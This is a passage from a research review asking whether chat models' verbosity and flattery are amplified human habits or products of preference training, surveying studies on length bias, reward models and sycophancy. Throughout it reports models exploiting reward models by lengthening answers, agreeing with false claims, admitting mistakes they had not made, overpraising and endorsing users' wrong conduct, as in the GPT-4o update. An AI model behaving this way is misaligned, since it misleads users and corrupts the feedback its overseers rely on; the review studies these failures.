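Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that this sign can mislead. They studied the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B. The usual training objective penalizes a crosscoder for using a feature in both models, which can shrink the feature's direction for the base model to zero even when the base model has the feature. After changing the objective, they found fewer false cases and a set of features that did seem specific to chat,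 including features for false information, personal questions to the model, and several kinds of refusal. In *SAE on activation differences*, Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025) later trained the dictionary directly on the difference between the two models' activations.

Features for refusal plausibly come from chat training, since a base model rarely has to decline a request. None of the features named here is for verbosity, flattery or hedging. Gemma's chat version was trained on both demonstrations and preferences, so a feature that appears only in that version could have come from either.

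Finding a feature in the base model doesn't show that the chat model uses it as a person would. Suppose a base model has a feature for cautious expert language, which is active in text about drug interactions. After preference training, the same feature becomes active when someone asks about a cannonball and a pumpkin. A crosscoder would class it as shared, and someone might report that the hedging was there all along. But InstructGPT's answer was strange because of where the caution appeared, and a dictionary of features doesn't record where people would use them. Someone could also mistake a new feature for evidence of a new habit, since a feature found only in the chat model might just mark the start of the user's turn and lead to ordinary prose.

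*Represented but misread* (2026) reports that, when asked whether chat messages came from a person or an AI, most of the tuned models associated long words, nouns and adjectives with AI more strongly than their base models did. The paper attributes this to post-training changing how models read out what they already represent. However, Qwen3's base model already made the association almost as strongly as its tuned version, and OLMo 2 moved in the opposite direction after training on demonstrations. The evidence is also correlational. If the explanation is right, researchers looking for new features in these models would find none, even though the models' judgments had changed. To learn whether training had extended an existing feature to new settings, researchers would have to record which prompts activate it before and after training, and then find out what people write in reply to the same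 prompts.

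## Verbosity

People call a model verbose for at least three reasons. If someone asks which bus goes to the airport, and the answer is the 42, a reply might also give the fare, the timetable and where to stand. That reply is longer than necessary, but the extra words add information. A reply can also use more words to give the same information, as in "The bus you will want to take in order to get to the airport is the 42 bus." Finally, a model might write about 150 words whatever the question, which readers can only notice by comparing several replies.

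A model can have any of these habits without the others, so each needs its own measurement. A word count is enough to measure length. Measuring padding requires counting words per unit of information, and measuring how well a model adapts requires comparing the lengths of its answers to different questions.

### Rewarding length alone

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues examined how much of RLHF's apparent success came from longer answers. They applied PPO to 7-billion-parameter Llama models already trained on demonstrations, using three sets of preferences. In WebGPT, people compared answers to general questions. In Stack, upvotes determined which of two technical answers was better on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. In RLCD, a language model wrote good and bad replies as instructed, so nobody judged them.

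| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Wins over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Wins over the starting model, longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

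To separate the effect of length from everything else, the researchers sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT, only 2% of the reward gain remained. That figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training were of similar length, but only 15% remained in a run with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer.

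Singhal and colleagues then dropped the learned reward and rewarded only closeness to a target length, such as 156 tokens on WebGPT. The resulting models beat the starting model about as often as those trained on the learned reward. The judges were language models imitating human annotators, and they may favor long answers themselves, but length alone didn't determine their choices. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer answers on average than length-only training did, but those answers won less often. Length-only training also did worse on these two sets without a KL penalty. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty ruled out repetitive filler, so the model had to write more descriptive answers to reach its target.

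Length predicted the reward models' scores much more strongly than it predicted the human labels. Always choosing the longer answer would match the human choices in WebGPT 55.7% of the time, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length among answers to the same question. When the researchers balanced the Stack data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the trained model's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than before training. The simulated judges preferred these to the standard model's answers 57% of the time. On RLCD, the same balancing only lowered the reward model's correlation with length from 0.67 to 0.62.

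### Correcting the reward

More recent work also finds that answers can improve without getting longer. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, against a reward model. With a standard reinforcement-learning method, the model's average answer on a benchmark of difficult user requests grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With a method that rescales the reward to discourage needless length, answers averaged 1,178 tokens, and the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. A language model scores this benchmark, but a bias toward longer answers can't explain the gain, because length barely changed.

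Removing the bias from the reward model beforehand is harder. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) tested a reward model trained on Skywork, a dataset whose labels don't favour longer answers, and found a correlation of 0.53 between its scores and length. The best correction tested lowered the correlation to 0.47. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a technical report from the company MiniMax, reports that measures taken before training often failed to prevent length bias once training began. The developers therefore monitored length throughout training and recalibrated the reward model whenever the model being trained began to exploit it.

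Penalizing length can create other problems. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model against a reward model while subtracting points for each token. Its answers became shorter, but it expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Its multiple-choice accuracy held steady. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or accuracy.

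The researchers conclude that optimization pressure moved from length to confidence. But a short answer has less room for qualifications or for working through a problem, so cutting words might produce both changes directly. None of the 30 published works they surveyed on reducing such biases reported enough evidence to show that a bias had disappeared rather than moved.

### People on the same tasks

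Chat models usually write more than people given the same task, though the gap varies widely. *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) had models write Twitter posts on 11 controversial topics. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compares answers to a survey question about how drone operators should handle people's data, and *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic* (2026) compares answers to class exercises. The table also includes the Stack answers, which people wrote for a site that rewards them with upvotes, and the persuasive messages from the discussion of human baselines. The survey figures are medians and the rest are averages.

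| Task | People | Models | Models' length as a multiple of people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class reflections | 440 characters | 1,578–2,329 characters | 3.6–5.3 |
| Short class answers | 92 characters | 204–306 characters | 2.2–3.3 |
| Survey answers | 12 words | 31 words | 2.6 |
| Twitter posts | about 140 characters | 210–270 characters | 1.5–1.9 |
| Persuasive messages | 200 words | 237 words | 1.2 |
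| Stack Exchange answers | 236 tokens | 257 tokens | 1.1 |

The gap is widest where people probably had little to gain by writing more and narrowest where they were trying to persuade readers or win votes, so incentives may explain much of the difference. But the tasks also differ in other ways, and the Stack figure comes from a 2023 model whose answers were already close to a length limit before PPO.

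The human baseline for Twitter is flawed because almost half of its 11,000 posts date from 2015–2017, and Twitter capped posts at 140 characters until November 2017. Those users couldn't have written the 230 characters that GPT-4o-mini averaged. But fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on general tweets from 2019, when the cap was 280, cut its average to about 150 characters. If that is close to the tweets' real average, people didn't write much more when the cap was higher.

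The experiment by Dawkins and colleagues shows that fine-tuning on at most 2,000 examples can shorten a chat model's posts to roughly human length. It doesn't compare a model before and after preference training, because the models they call "base" were already chat models before this fine-tuning.

The gap in length between models and people isn't limited to students and survey respondents in a hurry. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) found that all three chat models tested wrote significantly longer answers than therapists did.

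### What the extra words contain

In the drone survey, the models' answers were longer than people's but also mentioned more themes, with a median of four compared with one. Dividing the median length by the median number of themes gives about 8 words per theme for models and 12 for people. The calculation is rough, and a theme may be only a passing mention, but by this measure the models padded less than people did.

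In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) took 500 answers to factual questions from ten models and classified each part by what it contributed. The minimal answer made up about 42% of the text, additional helpful information 21%, irrelevant text 18%, explanation 11.5%, and conversational phrases such as "I hope that helps!" 5.2%. Restatements and closing summaries, the most familiar kinds of padding, made up only about 2%, although the annotators disagreed most about this category.

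The irrelevant text came largely from a few models, especially Microsoft's Phi-3 family. Phi-3-mini averaged 1,672 tokens on questions about tweets that people had answered in four. People pad essays by repeating their thesis, but they rarely answer a simple question and then continue for another thousand words. Such answers are arguably a new form of verbosity, but they look more like a failure to stop than a habit that a rater would encourage. The researchers used a setting that discourages repeated tokens, so a model that failed to stop could not easily repeat itself and may have produced unrelated text instead.

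The class exercises include padding that is easier to recognize. A student asked which of two pieces of code was easier to read gave one reason, the spacing. A model gave the same reason, listed the parts of the code that the spacing separated, and concluded that this made the logic easier to follow. The list adds detail, but the conclusion mostly repeats the opening. Students also repeat themselves this way when they have a word count to reach.

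*The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) reports a difference that may have less to do with human habits. Compression software shrinks repetitive text more because it stores repeated patterns in less space. Model text shrank more than human text of comparable length, and it became more compressible as it got longer, while human text did not. But ten different facts in ten similar sentences would also compress well, so the result could reflect uniform phrasing instead of padding. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) measured repetition at close range and scored human texts 16.4 and model texts 6.9, so people repeated themselves more on that measure.

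*Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) argues that because models use a narrower range of phrases, a person would probably express more ideas in the same number of words. This doesn't follow, because variety across a collection measures how much the texts differ from each other, not how many ideas each one contains. In the drone survey, the models' answers were more alike than people's but covered more themes.

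A more direct test is to shorten a text and measure how much information is lost. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) reports that when a model rewrote verbose maths solutions as briefly as possible, the solutions became 3.6 times shorter, but their compressed size fell by only about 40%. Stock phrases such as "Let us consider" had added length but little information. Shortening human solutions in the same way would show whether they contain as much padding.

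Some of the newest models seem to have nearly the opposite problem. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) compared nine recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, with human writing. All nine used rare word sequences more often than people did, and more often gave inanimate subjects to verbs that usually need a living one. For example, a model might write that an asymmetry "bites" instead of the fuller "causes a problem". Most models also strung more nouns together in conversation. Psychologists have linked these features to slower reading, although the study didn't test readers.

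Clark and colleagues suspect that this density comes from training on maths and code, where a program checks the answer and the explanation doesn't have to be clear to a reader. They couldn't test this on the large models, so they trained a small Qwen model to turn event records into sentences, with a penalty on length. It began to omit the optional "that" in phrases like "sure that", even in constructions that weren't in its training. Without a KL penalty, it chose the shorter form almost every time, whereas people vary with the context. Penalizing length can therefore make a model use a human shortcut more consistently than people do. A model with shortened sentences could also still write too many of them.

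### Whether length follows the question

Poddar and colleagues compared answers to five sets of questions that call for very different lengths. The table gives average lengths in tokens. People wrote the reference answers, except those for the Google searches, which came from Google's results.

| Questions | Reference answer | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About tweets | 4 | 13 | 23 | 1,672 |
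| About stories | 7 | 23 | 45 | 1,216 |
| From Bing searches | 23 | 40 | 128 | 1,620 |
| From Google searches | 27 | 63 | 142 | 1,334 |
| Mixed instructions | 68 | 78 | 123 | 1,445 |

GPT-4o-mini wrote five to six times as much as the reference on the first four sets, so it did adapt its length to the questions, but its answers were much longer than the references. On the mixed instructions, where the references were much longer, its answers were slightly shorter than on the Google searches. The length of Phi-3-mini's answers had no clear relation to what the questions needed.

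*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) tested 76 models on 304 prompts that need only a few words or one line of code, and counted the characters each model wrote beyond a minimal answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, added the fewest overall, about 23. When asked about the largest planet, it answered "Jupiter", while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 added facts such as the planet's diameter.

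Excess length depended on the prompt as well as the model. GPT-5.2 added a median of 21 characters to one-line coding answers and about 50 to factual ones. When the prompt was meaningless or vague and a short request for clarification would have been enough, the median was 190. Newer models tended to add more, but the correlation with release date was weak (0.21 across 57 models), and one that large would arise by chance more than one time in ten.

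By contrast, *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI in which average output on benchmark questions grew 2.2-fold a year for ordinary models and 5-fold for reasoning models. Working through steps often helps on benchmark problems, so output on them can grow quickly while answers to simple questions barely get longer.

### Length as a service

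Users may want longer answers. People often write briefly to save themselves effort, but a model has no such reason to leave out a useful fact. Poddar and colleagues compare the extra text to business class on a flight, which passengers may enjoy although it uses more energy and gets them there no sooner. About a third of the text in their sample was additional information or explanation, which some users would welcome. Singhal and colleagues also accept that optimizing for length can be legitimate because longer answers may be more informative.

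But a useful service would depend on what the user needed. A survey answer with four themes could meet that need, and so could a long reply to a beginner. Three facts about Jupiter probably wouldn't if someone asked only for its name. Borisov and colleagues cite research in which people preferred simple explanations for simple events, and raters usually rejected padded answers when the padding was the only difference. Qwen3-8B's score rose with almost no increase in length, which also counts against the idea that answers must be longer to be judged better. None of this shows how many users would choose the shorter answer to a given question, and a user who skips two paragraphs may be less annoyed than one who has to ask again.

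### How new the habit is

The case that models are verbose in ways that people are not is weak. People also add detail, explain too much and repeat their opening at the end. Phi-3's rambling is the clearest exception, but no evidence connects it to preference training. Long model texts are also unusually compressible, but this could have several causes.

How often and by how much models write more than people depends on which people they are compared with. The models' typical response is far longer than the average from students and survey respondents, but only 10–20% longer than the average where people wrote to persuade or for votes. The smaller gap favours calling verbosity an amplified human tendency. These comparisons are mostly between averages, so they don't show how many people write as much as the models do.

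The best argument that verbosity is a new product of optimization is that models write paragraphs even when a question needs only one word. However, the researchers wrote the minimal answers in the planet test themselves instead of collecting replies from people, and some people would probably mention that Jupiter is huge.

Long answers came first from human writers, who had filled Stack Exchange with them before any model learned from the site. Raters add a modest preference for length, which in ordinary comparisons may be a preference for the information that comes with it. The reward model is the most likely source of the excess, since it favoured length more than the labels justified both in Singhal's experiment and on Skywork. Small gains in score can then lengthen answers round by round, as in the earlier calculation. It is unknown whether the same holds for today's leading chat models,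 because their developers rarely publish the reward models.

We lack a measurement of how length and information increase with what a question requires, for people and models with the same incentive. The study proposed earlier, in which writers earn a bonus for pleasing raters, could provide this if its questions ranged from naming a planet to planning a career change and it counted the distinct facts in each reply. It would also need answers from the same model before and after preference training. If people working for the bonus also added Jupiter's diameter when asked only for the planet's name, the models' habit of adding such facts would no longer count as a new product of optimization.

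## Flattery

Whether a reply flatters the user depends on what the user did, so it can't be judged from the reply alone, as length can. Suppose someone tells a chat model that they missed their sister's wedding because it fell on Friday the 13th, which they say is when most car crashes happen. The model could agree with the false claim about crashes, praise the user for thinking so carefully, or endorse their decision to stay home. A reply can do any one of these without the others. For example, a model might correct the claim about crashes and still tell the user that they did nothing wrong.

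Researchers often call all three sycophancy, so a finding about one can easily pass for a finding about the others.

### Agreement and praise inside a model

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested whether models process agreement and praise separately. They took arithmetic problems and simple factual questions that a model could get right when asked neutrally, and added a user's claim, such as 18 − 12 = 5. Some replies accepted a false claim, some accepted a true one, and some included praise like "You are brilliant." For each behaviour, they averaged the model's internal activity over replies that showed it and subtracted the average over replies that didn't. The difference was a direction they could add to the model's activity while it wrote.

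Adding the direction for false agreement made Qwen3-30B accept more false claims but barely changed how often it praised the user. Adding the praise direction increased praise with little effect on how often the model accepted false claims. The pattern also held in two smaller models. In the early layers, the directions for agreeing with true claims and agreeing with false ones were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means identical. The similarity fell to 0.07 by layer 25, although the directions partly realigned later. The model's internal activity therefore differed between true and false claims even when its reply accepted both.

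The researchers inserted the praise into the replies themselves and did not separate deserved from undeserved praise, so the direction they found may represent complimentary wording in general. They also did not test endorsement of conduct. Two habits that are separate in a finished model could still have come from the same stage of training. Still, the result means that a developer who reduces false agreement may not reduce praise, and that evidence about the origin of one does not necessarily apply to the other.

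### Praise that the occasion does not call for

Praise is hard to judge because the same words can be kind to one person and absurd to another. In *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues compare the praise in a reply with the amount that the occasion warrants:

warranted praise = α × σ(b₀ + b₁ × (quality of the contribution − expected ability))

Here σ is the logistic function, which keeps the result within limits, and the researchers fitted α, b₀ and b₁ to their own judgments of 1,000 replies. Praise above the warranted amount counts as excess. Suppose a five-year-old with an expected ability of 0.2 and an engineer with an expected ability of 0.95 both solve an easy sum, so the quality is 1 for each. The child beats expectations by 0.8 and the engineer by only 0.05, so "Great work!" may suit the child but not the engineer.

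By this measure, excessive praise appeared in 15.1% of GPT-5.4's replies, 12.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, 29.0% of Qwen3 30B's and 32.3% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's. The rate varied more by subject than by model. Claude overpraised in 0.3% of replies about chemistry and 1.3% of those about economics, but in 41.9% of replies to users' moral reasoning. The rate for moral reasoning was 53.9% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for DeepSeek. When a user playing a teacher offered the meaningless sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance", Claude said it had a poetic quality.

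The rates depend on who decides how much praise is excessive. The researchers also asked two experienced American schoolteachers to judge the praise. The teachers agreed moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and somewhat less with the researchers (0.45). The study shows that models praise more than these judges think appropriate, but it did not collect replies from people for comparison. A human tutor might also praise too much, especially when responding to an essay on ethics, where no answer key could show that the praise was undeserved.

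### Whether base models already agree with users

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) started a long dispute about why models agree with users. In its tests, a user gives a short biography that reveals their views, then asks which of two opinions is better. Anthropic's larger models chose the user's side more often than its smaller ones did. The amount of RLHF made little difference, and the tendency was present even in models with no RLHF.

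The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist ran one of the tests on OpenAI's models and reported the results in a post, *openai base models are not sycophantic at any size*. The base model davinci agreed with the user 53.7% of the time and the newer base model davinci-002 53.5%, compared with 50% for random choice. Two models that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, agreed far more often. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning, so strong agreement can evidently appear without reinforcement learning.

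Commenters tried to explain the conflict. Perez asked whether the two analyses used the same statistic. If a model gives the user's side a probability of 60% on every question, its average is 60%, but the user's side is the more likely answer on 100% of the questions. Perez and colleagues had counted the questions on which the user's side was more likely, so a mild lean could have looked like total agreement. But when nostalgebraist counted questions too, the results for OpenAI's models hardly changed. Matching the end of Anthropic's prompt moved davinci only to 56.7% and davinci-002 to 52.6%.

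Another commenter doubted that the model with zero steps was a base model. In earlier work, Anthropic had first trained its models to behave as if they had just read 14 conversations with a polite, helpful assistant, and a model trained that way might well agree with users. Perez had already told nostalgebraist that the study included no such training. If that is right, the difference between the two companies' base models remains unexplained. It probably doesn't come from chatbot text on the web, because Perez and colleagues trained their models before much ChatGPT output was online.

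A base model's agreement may also just be accurate prediction. Perez and colleagues point out that internet text contains many conversations between people with similar views. On a forum for vegans, most replies to a vegan come from other vegans, so predicting agreement there is accurate. Anthropic's result still looked like a calibration failure to nostalgebraist, because nothing in the prompt indicates that this particular assistant shares the user's opinions. To settle this, researchers would have to measure how often the second speaker in such text shares the first speaker's stated view, and compare that rate with the model's probabilities.

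Even if the prediction is accurate, the resulting habit isn't quite a human one. The vegans on the forum agree with each other because they are vegans. A chat model that agrees with a vegan and then, in its next conversation, with a cattle farmer is reproducing the sincere agreement of like-minded people with every user, whatever that user believes.

### Agreement through the stages of training

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed three open models through training, separating the effect of demonstrations from that of preferences. The first test measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected. The second used the opinion questions from Perez and colleagues. The third scored the models' advice for reassurance, indirectness and acceptance of the user's assumptions. All figures are percentages.

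| Test | Model | Base | After demonstrations | After preferences | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Takes the user's side | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
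| Flattering advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the increase in flattering advice came before that stage. In OLMo 3, opinion agreement rose most after preference training, in a final stage that rewarded answers a program could verify, so people's taste for flattery did not directly affect the reward.

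These results are strong evidence that preference training isn't the only cause of flattery, but they don't rule out human preferences as a source. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, many of the demonstrations came from frontier models that had already gone through preference training, so the three models could have learned a flattering style by copying it. The base models are also recent enough that their training data could include chatbot replies from the web, so their agreement rate of about 72% doesn't confirm the 2022 result. Their high scores for giving up a correct answer may partly reflect confusion, because base models are unreliable in long exchanges.

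### What raters reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta agreed with users and gave feedback biased towards their views. All five commented more favourably on a text when the user claimed to like it. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. GPT-4 could identify hydrogen as the missing element in sodium bicarbonate, but confirmed nitrogen when the user tentatively suggested it.

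Sharma and colleagues tested whether raters had encouraged this. They had GPT-4 describe how the two responses differed on 23 features in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data, then estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, with the others held constant. Matching the user's beliefs was among the features that increased it most, but truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed the chance by more than about six percentage points.

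In another experiment, crowdworkers read prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, then chose between a reply that corrected the user with an explanation and one that convincingly agreed. They usually preferred the correction, though less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The crowdworkers didn't hold the misconceptions and couldn't look anything up. The experiment therefore measured whether a persuasive falsehood could fool them, and gives little evidence about whether people enjoy being agreed with. Raters who were fooled would still teach a reward model to favour false agreement, even if they had no taste for flattery.

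Optimizing for such a reward had mixed effects. When the researchers used Claude 2's reward model to select the highest-scoring of up to 32 responses from an earlier Claude model (best-of-n), the selected responses adopted fewer of the user's wrong answers and repeated the user's mistakes less often, such as crediting a poem by John Donne to Sylvia Plath. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, repeated mistakes and biased feedback became more common. The two procedures began from different models and used different prompts. According to the covariance theorem, the direction of change depends on the starting model's own responses, so the same reward can strengthen a habit in one model and weaken it in another.

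*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) checked whether raters reward agreement even when the user is wrong. It used votes from Chatbot Arena; Community Alignment, a collection of judgments by people in five countries; and Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which crowdworkers judged as if the requests were their own. A language model graded how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The last two rows give the share of comparisons the more agreeable response won minus the share it lost.

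| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| More agreeable response won | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Less agreeable response won | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap for valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters generally favour agreement, but often when the user is right. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions and strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims. This fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that the bias is worse when the person asking the question also judges the answer. But the datasets differ in many other ways, including which models wrote the responses.

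A weak preference can have a large effect. In HH-RLHF, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the comparisons in which the two differed, which corresponds to a reward advantage of about 0.36. With a β of 10, as in the earlier calculation about favoured words, the reweighting formula would multiply the odds of the more agreeable response by about 35. This assumes that agreement itself caused the wins, but the more agreeable responses may also have been better in other ways. Favouring agreement is reasonable mainly when the user is right, and if a reward model learns to favour it regardless, training will increase agreement with false claims too.

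Automated judges can also encourage flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that might lead a language model to grade flattering answers highly. They trained a small Llama model with grading instructions that either emphasized or suppressed these values. After 1,000 steps, emphasizing the values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. Randomly chosen values increased such agreement in some cases and reduced it in others, so the risk depends on how a developer words the instructions.

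### Advice from models and from people

Researchers have compared how often models and people approve of someone's conduct, a comparison that is mostly missing from the evidence on agreement and praise. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models 3,027 requests for advice and measured how often the replies explicitly approved of what the user had done. They also used 2,000 posts from Reddit's r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about problematic acts such as deception. The preprint reports that models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, and the version that *Science* published in March 2026 gives 49%.

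For the requests for advice, the preprint reports a human endorsement rate of 39% and says that models endorsed actions 47% more. This could mean a model rate of about 57%, if the increase is relative, or 86%, if it is in percentage points. The second reading is more likely, because the chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate. The percentages also exclude replies that took no explicit position, which left only 885 of the 3,027 replies for the typical model.

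Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, tested a broader idea with a benchmark called ELEPHANT. It draws on sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of face, the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. Someone can protect another person's face by approving of them or by avoiding anything that sounds like criticism or an order. The table gives averages for eight models and for people answering the same requests.

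| Behaviour in advice | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reassures the user emotionally | 76% | 22% |
| Uses indirect or hedged language | 87% | 20% |
| Suggests only coping or reflection | 53% | 17% |
| Accepts the user's assumptions | 90% | 60% |

One longboarder asked how to become fearless again after some bad falls and a near miss with a car. A human replied that fear is a valuable friend, while GPT-4o offered strategies for rebuilding confidence. On the Reddit posts, models said the poster was not at fault in 42% of cases where the forum had blamed them. This figure is conservative because the researchers counted any mention of wrongdoing as blame.

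Cheng, Lee and colleagues took the human replies in these comparisons from top-voted Reddit comments and professional columnists. Voters chose the comments and columnists write for a whole readership, so these advisers are unusual in not having to please the person who asked. If six of ten commenters sympathize with someone but the bluntest reply gets the most votes, the baseline will contain only the blunt reply. A chat model, by contrast, answers one user in private and may have learned from that user's ratings.

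The researchers selected Reddit posts in which the forum had blamed the poster, so the human endorsement rate is 0% by definition, even for posts that divided the commenters. An impartial reader who agreed with the forum 80% of the time and erred equally in both directions would clear the poster in 20% of these cases and look like a flatterer by comparison. Posts in which the forum had excused the poster would distinguish the two, since the impartial reader would wrongly blame 20% of those posters and a flatterer would blame almost none. Cheng, Yu and colleagues collected 2,000 such posts, so their data allow this check.

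A later version of ELEPHANT, which Yang and colleagues describe, has a neater solution. It presents each conflict twice, once from each person's side, and counts a model as sycophantic if it tells both people they are not at fault. Sometimes neither is, but a model that gives this answer to both sides in most conflicts is probably siding with whoever is speaking.

People who ask for advice seem to like endorsement. In one of the experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either sided with them or did not. Those whose model sided with them rated its replies about 9% higher in quality and trusted it more. They also felt more in the right and were less willing to make amends.

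In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), by contrast, participants found a model instructed to be more sycophantic less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. The study had 1,500 participants and 30 tasks, such as investing money or dividing it with a stranger. The two findings are compatible, because the ordinary model already flattered users and raised more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. People may prefer some flattery to none without wanting more than current models provide. The tasks also differ, and someone choosing an investment may want less comfort than someone who has fallen out with a friend.

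In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (2025), Batzner, Stocker and colleagues object that research on sycophancy leaves out human perception. Flattery is an attempt to win someone's favour, yet none of the studies they reviewed measured whether people found the replies flattering. They suggest calling an untested pattern "agreeableness bias" instead. Later studies answer part of this criticism. Schoolteachers judged excessive praise, and Conlon and Schwardmann had research assistants rate some of their conversations. But participants in Cheng, Lee and colleagues' experiments rated quality and trust, and language models counted the endorsements. The resulting endorsement rates don't show whether a reader would take "That makes sense" as approval or as ordinary politeness before a disagreement.

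### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o shows what can happen when the people who ask a model questions also supply its reward. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's explanation of the episode, says in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison that the company's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary of the company's account, reports that OpenAI blamed overtraining on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. This new signal had weakened other reward models that had held flattery in check.

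OpenAI had asked its testers to concentrate on tone and style, and it released the update despite their doubts because users in trials responded well. It restored an earlier version a few days later. The episode is good evidence that a change in reward can increase flattery in a deployed model, whatever its base model does. But the evidence comes from the developer's diagnosis after the event, not from an experiment that changed only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's explanation also doesn't show whether users rewarded the flattery itself or a generally warmer manner.

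The model's reply to the user who felt like a god and a prophet, "Incredibly powerful", was a familiar kind of praise that any motivational speaker might use. The praise was stronger than in earlier versions of GPT-4o, since users noticed the change within days, but nobody can say how far it exceeded what people do without a count of comparable human replies. The clearest difference from human behavior is the setting, because the model admired a stranger for a claim that would worry most people if they heard it from a friend, and that only someone like a devoted follower might admire.

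### How human each behaviour is

Agreement with false claims has human roots, since people often defer to others and mostly talk with those who share their views. Agreeing with every side in turn seems new. Claude 1.3 also admitted to mistakes it had not made on 98% of questions, which is probably far above the rate for people who know the answer, although Sharma and colleagues didn't test people in the same way. Preference training is at most a partial cause, because agreement was often strong before the training and sometimes fell afterwards.

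Excessive praise is best described as an amplified human tendency that has spread to new settings. People overpraise, particularly when encouraging a beginner, but few would congratulate an engineer on a simple sum. The GPT-4o update links a change in reward to more flattery more directly than anything in the evidence on agreement. There is still no human rate of excessive praise for comparison, but researchers could measure one by asking tutors to answer the prompts from *Sycophantic Praise*.

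Models endorse users' conduct much more often than published human advice does. The Reddit selection cannot explain the large gap on open requests, which did not use it. The choice of baseline still matters more for endorsement than for any other behaviour, because friends, and advisers who depend on the asker's goodwill, have reasons to approve that a Reddit commenter lacks. Until researchers measure advice written under those incentives, the high rate is better evidence of an amplified human tendency than of a strategy that people would not use.

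## Hedging

Lambert lists hedging with verbosity and flattery among the signs of overoptimization, yet several studies have found that preference training makes models hedge less. Part of the disagreement comes from the word itself, which covers at least four kinds of writing. Suppose someone asks a chat model whether they can safely eat rice that has been in the fridge for five days. The model might give any of these replies:

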